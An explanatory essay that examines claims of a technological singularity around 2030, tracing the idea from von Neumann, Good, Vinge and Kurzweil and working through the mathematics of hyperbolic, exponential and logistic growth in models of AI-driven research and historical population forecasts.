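# A technological singularity around 2030: the forecasts, the mathematics of growth, and whether greater intelligence means unlimited capability

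## What the 2030 claim says and what its terms mean

The technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared period in which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and writers have since proposed many dates for it, a fair number of them near 2030. In the usual version of the 2030 claim, AI systems become good enough at research around that year to improve AI systems, each improved system brings the next improvement sooner, and science and industry then advance faster than anyone can follow. In the boldest version, ever more intelligent machines will also be able to do anything.

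A person can believe the claim about the date without believing the claim about unlimited power, and vice versa. AI systems could take over AI research in 2030 and reach the limit of their capability in 2032. It is also possible that their capability has no limit but that its growth might take two centuries.

### Three events near 2030

People who forecast a singularity near 2030 mean different things by it, and some mean a feature of a graph. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire start from a list of milestones that runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The milestones come faster and faster, and a very simple function that goes to infinity at about 2029 describes this acceleration well. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, meaning a finite date at which the graph has a vertical asymptote because the modelled quantity passes every finite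 value as the date approaches. Korotayev and LePoire see no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration near 2029. They interpret the date as the point after which change slows down for the long term.

Andrey Korotayev, the first of that pair, has also given 2030 a different meaning. In an interview with IQ.HSE, a magazine of HSE University in Moscow, he said that one singularity occurred in 2018 and that the world has been decelerating since. He expects a new wave of acceleration to begin around 2030 and reach its own singularity in about 2106, give or take twenty or thirty years. He expects medicine to lead the wave because ageing populations will pay for it. He thinks the 2030s will be more inventive than the 2010s but sees no reason why they should outdo the 1950s and 1960s.

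Most people who work on AI instead mean the date by which AI systems can take over the work of improving AI. An intelligence explosion might follow, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research. Forecasts of this date are based mainly on recent trends in what AI systems can do, and not on the history of the galaxy.

These dates are not independent evidence for one event, because they don't all refer to the same event. The people who published the 2029 curve expect a slowdown at the point where the AI forecasters expect a take-off, so anyone who cites the curve in support of the take-off is using its date but ignoring the slowdown.

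### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam devotes one sentence to the idea and mentions no date, mechanism or thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes values arbitrarily close to any given number. A mathematician using the phrase strictly would mean wild behaviour rather than a steady climb to infinity, but Ulam's sentence doesn't make clear whether von Neumann used it strictly.

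The mechanism is about as old as the word "singularity". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would soon outstrip people once machine thinking had started. The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback process in 1959, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gave it the form now usually quoted. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

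The first step of this argument is fairly secure. If people built the machine and it designs machines better than they do, it should be able to improve on their work. Good's argument leaves open how large each later improvement is and how long it takes, and people disagree about dates mostly because they disagree about those two quantities. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

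Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, popularized the term "singularity", which Chalmers (2010) traces to an opinion article Vinge published in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This forecast is probably the best-known source of the 2030 date, and it rests largely on the trend in computer hardware. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less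 powerful than the brain. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, hardware progress might level off and the singularity might never come.

His forecast also covered more than AI. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Success by any of these routes by his date would have fulfilled the forecast. Seventeen years later, Vinge (2010) kept the same range in *The Technological Singularity*.

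Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, gives two dates that people often confuse. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he expects an AI system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody can tell it from a person in a text conversation. He first made that forecast in 1999. He places the singularity itself around 2045, by which time he expects people to have connected their brains to computers and extended their minds many millions of times over. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book's argument, the book rejects the early 2030s as the date of the singularity because intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

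Vinge and Kurzweil roughly agree about when machines will match human intelligence, but they disagree about how quickly that intelligence will then change everything else. Vinge pictured a post-human era within a month or two, perhaps within a day or two. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity.

### Three uses of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were combining distinct ideas under the name "singularity", and he separated three of them.

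- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago. In its strong form the thesis is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones (curves with a constant doubling time), and that one can read arrival dates off them. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.
- **A limit to prediction.** Once minds smarter than ours are making the decisions, we cannot say what they will do. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's thesis, and Yudkowsky treats it as the original meaning of the word.
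- **An intelligence explosion.** This is Good's feedback process. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky himself defended, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The mild versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the limit to prediction and the intelligence explosion. It forecasts what happens beyond that limit, and it keeps progress on the old trend when progress should outpace it once faster minds do the work. The claim of unlimited capability also conflicts with the limit to prediction, because if nobody can foresee what happens after the singularity, nobody can foresee that machines will be able to do anything they like.

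None of the three requires anything to become infinite. Even in Yudkowsky's strong explosion, the ascent ends at physical limits. Chalmers records a "very strict" sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. *Models of singularity* (2011), a catalogue of the meanings in use, includes *infinite progress in finite time* but notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. Kurzweil calls his own use of the word a metaphor and adds that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He is right, because an exponential curve has a finite value on every date. A mathematical singularity requires growth faster than exponential, but a technological singularity could happen without a mathematical one.

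### Two uses of "inflection point"

"Inflection point" causes more trouble than "singularity", because its two common meanings point in opposite directions.

In mathematics, the inflection point of a rising curve that levels off is where the slope stops increasing and starts to fall. The standard example is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts like an exponential and flattens out at a ceiling. An ordinary logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached exactly half the height of its ceiling. In everyday speech, an inflection point is the moment when a curve seems to turn sharply upward. Someone who predicts an inflection point in 2030 may therefore mean that progress slows in 2031 or that it speeds up sharply.

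Korotayev and LePoire use the phrase in the mathematical sense. So does the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose view *Models of singularity* summarises: technology and the economy follow a logistic curve on the large scale, and the singularity is the point where acceleration gives way to deceleration. An early FAQ of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, also defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition contains no argument, and asked why such a moment would be interesting. The objection seems fair to the FAQ but less fair to Modis, because an ordinary logistic curve limits future growth. If its midpoint falls around 2030, total growth after that point, measured on the same scale, would about equal total growth before it, which would count against unlimited capability.

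The everyday sense fits Kurzweil's remark that in the early 2020s we entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential curve has no such part, as his own figures show. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it did in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. On an ordinary scale, the line for those eighteen years is almost flat before it shoots up near the end. A plot of the eighteen years before 2005 at the same growth rate, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, looks identical, but the line shoots up just before 2005. Where the curve seems to bend therefore depends on the axes chosen. How much the quantity matters to people can still change at a particular date, and Kurzweil may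 mean this, since he goes on to describe trends that hardly anyone noticed in 2000 and that now affect billions of lives.

### From intelligence to things built

Intelligence, in the narrow sense used here, is how well a system solves problems and learns across many kinds of task. Capability is what a system can bring about in the world with the data, tools, materials and permissions it has. For example, even with a perfect design for a bridge, somebody still has to drill into the riverbed to find out what lies under it, get permission to build, deliver the steel, and wait for the concrete to harden. A more intelligent designer may use less steel or finish a month sooner, so intelligence adds to capability, but how much it adds depends on everything else the job requires.

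Some writers define intelligence more broadly. Muehlhauser (2012), in a paper separate from the timeline, defines it as an agent's capacity to optimize the world efficiently, across many domains, according to the agent's preferences. This definition usefully avoids making human minds the standard, but it includes an agent's effect on the world in the meaning of intelligence. The claim that more intelligence means more power then becomes true by definition, so it is not evidence of how quickly a more intelligent agent could build something like a bridge.

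More intelligence can also mean either a faster mind or a better kind of mind. Vinge called the first, a human-like mind that merely runs faster, "weak superhumanity" and the second "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He noted that most speculation about superintelligence nevertheless assumes only the faster kind.

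A chain of steps connects a faster computer to a finished bridge. Computing power and better algorithms produce more intelligent systems. Those systems do research that produces ideas, and experiments show which of the ideas are true. People or machines then have to turn the results into things such as medicines, power stations and chip factories. Chip factories make more computing power, so the end of the chain feeds back into its beginning.

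Some steps take longer than others. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* compares the ways AI could speed up its own progress and finds the shortest delays in software, where a round of improvement means training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it means building new factories. Forethought also expects AI systems to automate the software loop first. A forecast that AI research will accelerate sharply by 2030 may depend on little more than the early part of the chain, while a forecast that the physical world will change just as fast depends on all of it.

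Vinge passes quickly over the step from research to experiment. He reasoned that people outpace natural selection because they can ask "what if" in their heads instead of waiting for the world to try each possibility, and that machines would run such simulations far faster still. This works when the simulation already contains the relevant facts. A bridge designer can simulate the load of a thousand lorries because engineers know how steel bends, but can't use a simulation to find out how deep the clay goes at a site where nobody has drilled.

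A slow step limits how much time a project can save by speeding up the others. If a project takes two years, one spent thinking and the other waiting for test results, then infinitely fast thought still leaves a one-year project. Similarly, a limit at any one step would limit overall capability. Unbounded capability therefore requires that more computing keep producing more intelligence, that more intelligence keep producing discoveries, and that discoveries keep leading to things people can build.

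## When fast growth becomes a mathematical singularity

In an intelligence explosion, better AI systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. Whether this loop reaches infinity on paper depends on how strongly each gain speeds up the next, and most models express that strength through one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of how capable the AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on A. Doubling A doubles the speed when p = 1 and quadruples it when p = 2.

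### Exponents below, equal to and above 1

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives three kinds of solution.

- For p below 1, A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt. A rises like a power of time: along a straight line if p = 0, and eventually like the square of time if p = ½.
- For p equal to 1, A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- For p above 1, A = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)), where T = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)). As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and A passes every finite value. This is hyperbolic growth, and T is the date of its singularity.

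The doubling times show why. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is below 1, the doublings get longer, and if p is exactly 1, they all take the same time. In both cases, infinitely many doublings take forever. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

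In AI research, two opposing effects determine p. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour. The number λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, the exponent on A is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then labour rises in proportion to A, because a system that is twice as efficient does twice as much work on the same chips. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. That is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or in other words whenever the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord himself writes r for the exponent p, so the letter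 means different things in different papers.)

In this version of the model, A measures efficiency, so the amount of research labour explodes, not the intelligence of any one system. Ord treats this version as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research sectors and from higher economic output to research funding. One of its simulations reaches a singularity within six years.

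### Infinitely many doublings in 19 months

Suppose p is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. These figures come from the working paper behind GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which considers what might follow if AI systems took over all AI research. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.763, times as long as the last. The first six take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months.

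An exponential with the same first doubling has grown only about 19-fold by then. The hyperbola completes nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, by 17.3 months, and its infinitely many remaining doublings all take place in the next seven weeks. The working paper stops its sum at nine doublings. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

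Small choices of definition change the date. Li and colleagues point out that "a doubling time of 4.5 months" can also describe the growth rate at the start. Under that definition, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up during it, and the singularity arrives after 16.65 months instead of 19. The exponent is also open to question. It comes from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the research labour more than doubles the speed of progress. The standard model Ord describes keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With that restriction, an exponent of 1.39 would require a β of at most 0.61.

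Setting a minimum doubling time of one month, and changing nothing else, removes the singularity. The first six doublings are unaffected and bring A to 64 times its starting level after a little over 15 months. The seventh would have taken 0.89 months but now takes one, as does every later doubling. Only finitely many doublings can occur before any given date, so A is always finite. Growth is still fast, with A reaching about 860 times its starting level by month 19 and about 28,000 times by month 24.

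As Ord explains, people who use these equations mostly claim only that a hyperbola fits part of the path better than an exponential does. That part may be brief and still cover a very large range of capability, because a hyperbola rises so steeply near its singularity.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is either no faster than exponential or else it has a singularity. Ord shows that this sharp divide comes from the choice of equation. He replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that

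dA/dt = f(A)

and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. When A rises at speed f(A), a small step of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the steps gives the total:

T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a singularity at T. Otherwise, A never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord also requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases, because otherwise A would stall at some level.

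For growth to overtake every exponential, it is enough that the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. The blow-up condition asks for more, and some functions satisfy one requirement without the other. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, the natural logarithm of A. This rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually grows faster than any exponential. However, the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) minus its value at the start, which also rises without limit, although very slowly. A therefore stays finite at every later time, and there is no singularity. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a doubly exponential curve. If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

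Ord's appendix lists many such functions. A few of them show where the border lies:

| f(A) | How A grows with time | Singularity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √A | like t² | No |
| A | exponentially | No |
| A log A | doubly exponentially | No |
| A (log A)² | like e^(1/(T−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | like 1/(T−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | like 1/(T−t) | Yes |

The zone between exponential growth and a singularity looks narrow in this table, and Ord agrees that it is for equations of this type. But he describes how research could fall within it. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge,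 or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Rising growth rates in AI do not by themselves imply a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. Someone who assumes that A grows at the rate kA^p will instead conclude from the same figures that a singularity lies ahead.

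We cannot tell from data alone whether growth will reach a singularity, because the integral covers every level of A up to infinity, including levels nobody has reached. Ord concludes that a measured exponent above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so that the smallest gain in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company must design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker also amplifies sound in steps, but at a distance of 30 metres each step takes only about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes it well enough. Rounds of AI improvement, however, can take months or years.

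Suppose first that every round takes three months. By any date, only finitely many rounds have finished, and each has added a finite amount to A, so A is still finite, however large the gains are.

The equation dA/dt = A² has a singularity, so squaring makes a good test. If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, the successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, so A passes three million after fifteen months. This growth is much faster than exponential, but every value is finite. With one round as the unit of time, the solution to the continuous equation goes to infinity at t = 1, the end of the first round, when A in the stepwise version has reached 2.

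Shortening the rounds still doesn't produce a singularity if their length never falls below some minimum. If every round takes at least a day, for example, growth can be no faster than it would be with one-day rounds throughout, and one-day rounds produce no singularity.

A singularity is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about completing infinitely many steps. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If instead the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. About 12,000 rounds then fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but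 no finite period contains infinitely many.

If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, the gains can be small. They can even shrink from round to round, as long as their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity, and that doing better on one cannot make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, but the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first. The total time is then infinite, so there is no singularity. In the other, A gains only 1/n in the nth round, but that round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first. This produces a singularity after about a hundred years if the first round takes a year.

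On a graph, a singularity requires the slope, which is rise divided by run, to go to infinity. A continuous equation doesn't show whether the slope is increasing because the rise is growing or because the run is shrinking. When growth happens in separate rounds, the run, which is the time each round takes, has to shrink to zero, however large the rise in each round.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A doubling time that stays at a month or more limits A to exponential growth in the long run, but a generation time fixed at three months does not. In the squaring example, the fifth round multiplies A about 1,800-fold. That is nearly eleven doublings in three months, or one every eight days, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero after that. A forecaster who saw this trend might well predict a singularity, even though the example doesn't have one.

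In two older models, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, assumed in 1985 that AI systems would take over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In 1999 and 2003 Moravec showed that speed need not double each time. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, the rounds add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

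Both models assume that faster thinking shortens the whole improvement loop. Ord objects that keeping computer speeds doubling has taken more and more labour and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes some minimum time to produce, however quickly it is designed. He thinks it very unlikely that the time taken by any loop that matters can shrink to zero.

Li and colleagues reach a matching result for delays in deployment. In their model, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on how good today's systems are, but the research labour comes from systems that were finished a fixed time ago. If the delay is three months, the labour for the next three months comes from systems that already exist, so it is finite, and A can rise only by a finite amount. The same is true of every later three-month period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore removes the singularity, whatever the returns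 to research.

The growth that remains is roughly doubly exponential. With a delay of three months and the same returns as before, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after one such period and a trillionfold gain after the next.

The proof assumes that all of the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not apply if some improvements took effect instantly. Ord accepts that very quick loops exist, since an AI system can, within seconds, rewrite the software that organises its own work. He expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. The case against a singularity depends on this expectation, which is an engineering judgement and has not been proved.

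### A spread of dates

Even when the equation has a singularity, a single date such as "19 months" is misleading. Research progresses through separate ideas, and nobody knows when the next one will come. Li and colleagues model this by having ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor, and ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(p−1), so average growth matches the original equation.

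In this model, the singularity is certain if p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only its date. The date varies more when each idea brings a larger improvement. If each idea doubles A, the average date is again 19 months, but there is a 5% chance that the singularity comes before month 9.7 and a 5% chance that it comes after month 31.9. If each idea improves A by only 1%, the same 90% range runs from 15.5 to 17.9 months, because the luck averages out over many ideas. (This range lies around 16.7 months rather than 19 because Li and colleagues fix the initial growth rate.) If each idea improves A tenfold, the range runs from 6.9 to 57 months. Nobody knows which size is realistic, and Li and colleagues stress that these figures are not forecasts.

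As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time left. Suppose again that each idea doubles A. When the next doubling is expected to take a month, the time left before the singularity averages 4.2 months, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 months. When the next doubling is expected to take a week, the time left averages 4.2 weeks, with a range from 2.1 to 7.1 weeks. The late end of the range is always about 3.3 times as far off as the early end, because each idea restarts the same random process at a faster speed.

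Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of completing a twelve-month response in time, people would need to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the first doubling takes only 4.5 months, so even starting at the outset would be too late for a 95% chance.

All of this assumes that p is known. If it is uncertain, very late dates become much more likely, because a value barely above 1 puts the singularity very far away. Li and colleagues try an illustrative range of values and find a median wait of about 17 months in the cases with a singularity, but 15% of those cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite, so under this kind of uncertainty the singularity has no average date.

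### Ceilings, and what early data can show

A logistic curve follows the equation

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops. The slope, kA − kA²/K, is an upside-down parabola in A, and it is greatest at A = K/2, which is why the inflection point comes at half the height of the ceiling.

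The table below compares four curves that all start at 1 and reach 2 after 4.5 months. The logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola has p = 1.39.

| Month | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola | Hyperbola with no doubling shorter than a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 54 | 54 |
| 19 | 19 | 18 | infinite | 860 |
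| 24 | 40 | 39 | – | 28,000 |

Halfway through the first doubling, the exponential and the logistic are both at 1.41 and the hyperbola is at 1.38. That difference of about 2% is smaller than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI progress, so the data at that stage fit all three curves about equally well. The hyperbola separates from the others during the next doubling. The logistic stays within 2% of the exponential for the whole 19 months and does not reach its inflection point until about month 45. It is also almost impossible to estimate the height of the ceiling from early data, because raising it tenfold delays the inflection point by about fifteen months and makes hardly any difference before then.

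The two hyperbola columns are identical up to month 15, so data from those months cannot show whether growth will reach a singularity or a minimum doubling time will prevent it.

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. They assume the observer knows the starting rate and the degree of acceleration to look for, and sees every idea as it arrives. If each idea doubles A, the observer needs nine ideas to keep the chance of error below 5%. These take 17.3 months on average, after which there is a 90% chance that between 0.85 and 2.8 months remain before the singularity. If each idea raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months and leave ten months. Real observers see papers and product releases instead of ideas and do not know the starting rate, so they would need longer if the model is right.

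### Ord's four phases

A ceiling is only one kind of limit. The curve settles into a straight line if something limits how much A can rise in a month, and into an exponential if something limits the percentage growth rate. A minimum generation time limits the percentage growth rate when every round improves A by the same percentage. Ord thinks that case is quite plausible and uses it to sketch an explosion in four phases, numbered 0 to 3.

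In phase 0 people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1 AI systems take over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so A grows faster than exponentially. In phase 2 the rounds have become about as short as they can be, and A grows exponentially again at a much higher rate. In phase 3 A passes its inflection point and levels off as it approaches its ceiling. A graph of the last two phases looks like a logistic curve.

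In everyday usage, the "inflection point" of this path is the start of phase 1, when the curve begins to turn upward. The mathematical inflection point comes in phase 3, and A might grow many times larger between the two.

Phase 1 is also where a hyperbola is most likely to fit the data. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds would take only ten times as long as the first, and anyone who fitted a curve at that stage could calculate a date for the singularity. In Ord's scheme, the growth rate stops rising before that date because the rounds cannot keep getting shorter. The date is then an upper limit on how long the equation can hold, and nothing special has to happen when it arrives.

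Even so, an explosion would bring rapid change. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would produce a decade of progress at the old pace.

### How the choice of measure can create a singularity

The letter A has stood for "some measure" of capability, and the choice of measure can affect the result. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord sees no obvious way to decide which description is right.

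The choice of scale can therefore affect whether growth counts as faster than exponential. It has much less effect on whether the growth has a singularity, because if a quantity rises past every finite value by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

The exception is a pair of measures where one has a maximum and the other does not. Ord's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. A system that fails in 10% of its tasks completes about ten tasks per failure. Suppose its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. After five months it fails once in twenty tasks, and after nine months once in a hundred. After ten months it never fails, so the time between failures is infinite. That time follows an exact hyperbola, the curve that dA/dt = kA^p produces with p = 2, while reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over the same ten months.

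Physicists encountered this kind of problem in an early description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. They took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole. Ord borrows their term for such a case, "coordinate singularity".

Time horizons can behave similarly. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure, and many forecasts rely on it. A system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests would succeed at them however long they were, so its time horizon would be infinite. It might still learn slowly, need far more examples than a person does or lack originality, because the tests do not measure those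 things.

Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, has no obvious maximum, but skill at a given kind of work might have one. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suspects that performance on work that computers can't check could level off even with unlimited effective compute.

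An infinite time horizon would also do little to bring about the other singularities described here. Those require ever shorter rounds of improvement, and a system that can work for longer does not necessarily finish a round sooner.

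## Dates drawn from the long history of growth

People were calculating dates for a singularity from long-run historical data well before anyone measured progress in AI. The method is to fit a hyperbola to a quantity such as world population, economic output or the pace of major milestones, and to take the date at which the curve reaches infinity as the forecast.

When the growth exponent p is 2, one divided by the quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so two data points are enough to calculate a date. The world had about 1.625 billion people in 1900 and 3.7 billion in 1970. Dividing 1 by those figures, in billions, gives 0.615 and 0.270, a fall of about 0.0049 a year. At that rate the line reaches zero 55 years after 1970, in 2025. Using the 1950 population of 2.5 billion instead of the 1970 figure gives 2043.

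### The population curve of 1960

The most famous of these dates is Friday, 13 November 2026. It comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They began with the textbook equation for exponential growth, in which births and deaths are both proportional to population. They then let growth per person rise with the population, arguing that people who can communicate also cooperate, so larger populations do better against nature.

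As Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population between the start of the Christian era and 1958. The best fit had p close to 2 and a singularity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, he supposedly chose the exact day as a joke.

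The prediction was conditional, as the paper's subtitle makes clear: population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect this to happen and was using the equation to illustrate a point.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev uses a rounded version of the equation, in which population equals 215 billion divided by the number of years left until 2027. This version fits the historical estimates well until about 1970.

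| Year | Rounded equation | Estimated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | 209 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 408 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 947 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.7 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 30.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

In early October 2026, a few weeks before the predicted date, the world has about 8.3 billion people, whereas the original equation gives more than a trillion.

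The population's growth rate diverged from this hyperbola before its size did. On the hyperbola, the population would have grown by 1.75% in 1970, 3% in 1994 and 10% in 2017. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Korotayev dates the turn to 1973.

Total world population took longer than its growth rate to fall behind the 1960 curve, because it had been running above it. For about twenty years, the total seemed to confirm the curve even though the growth rate had already fallen below it. Umpleby's list of the debate includes a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday. The total drops below Korotayev's rounded version of the curve sooner, because that version lies higher than the original.

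The turn came from what demographers call the demographic transition. As incomes and schooling rose and more children survived, parents chose to have fewer. Food and space did not run out, and the population figures up to 1958 gave no sign of the coming change.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

The dates 2029 and 2027 come from two lists of events that Korotayev (2018) analysed in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Theodore Modis compiled the first, which Kurzweil reproduced in his 2005 book. Its 27 entries begin with the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago and include the first flowering plants, stone tools, writing and the steam engine. The last entry, dated to about 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second list, which has 20 "biospheric revolutions",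 from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

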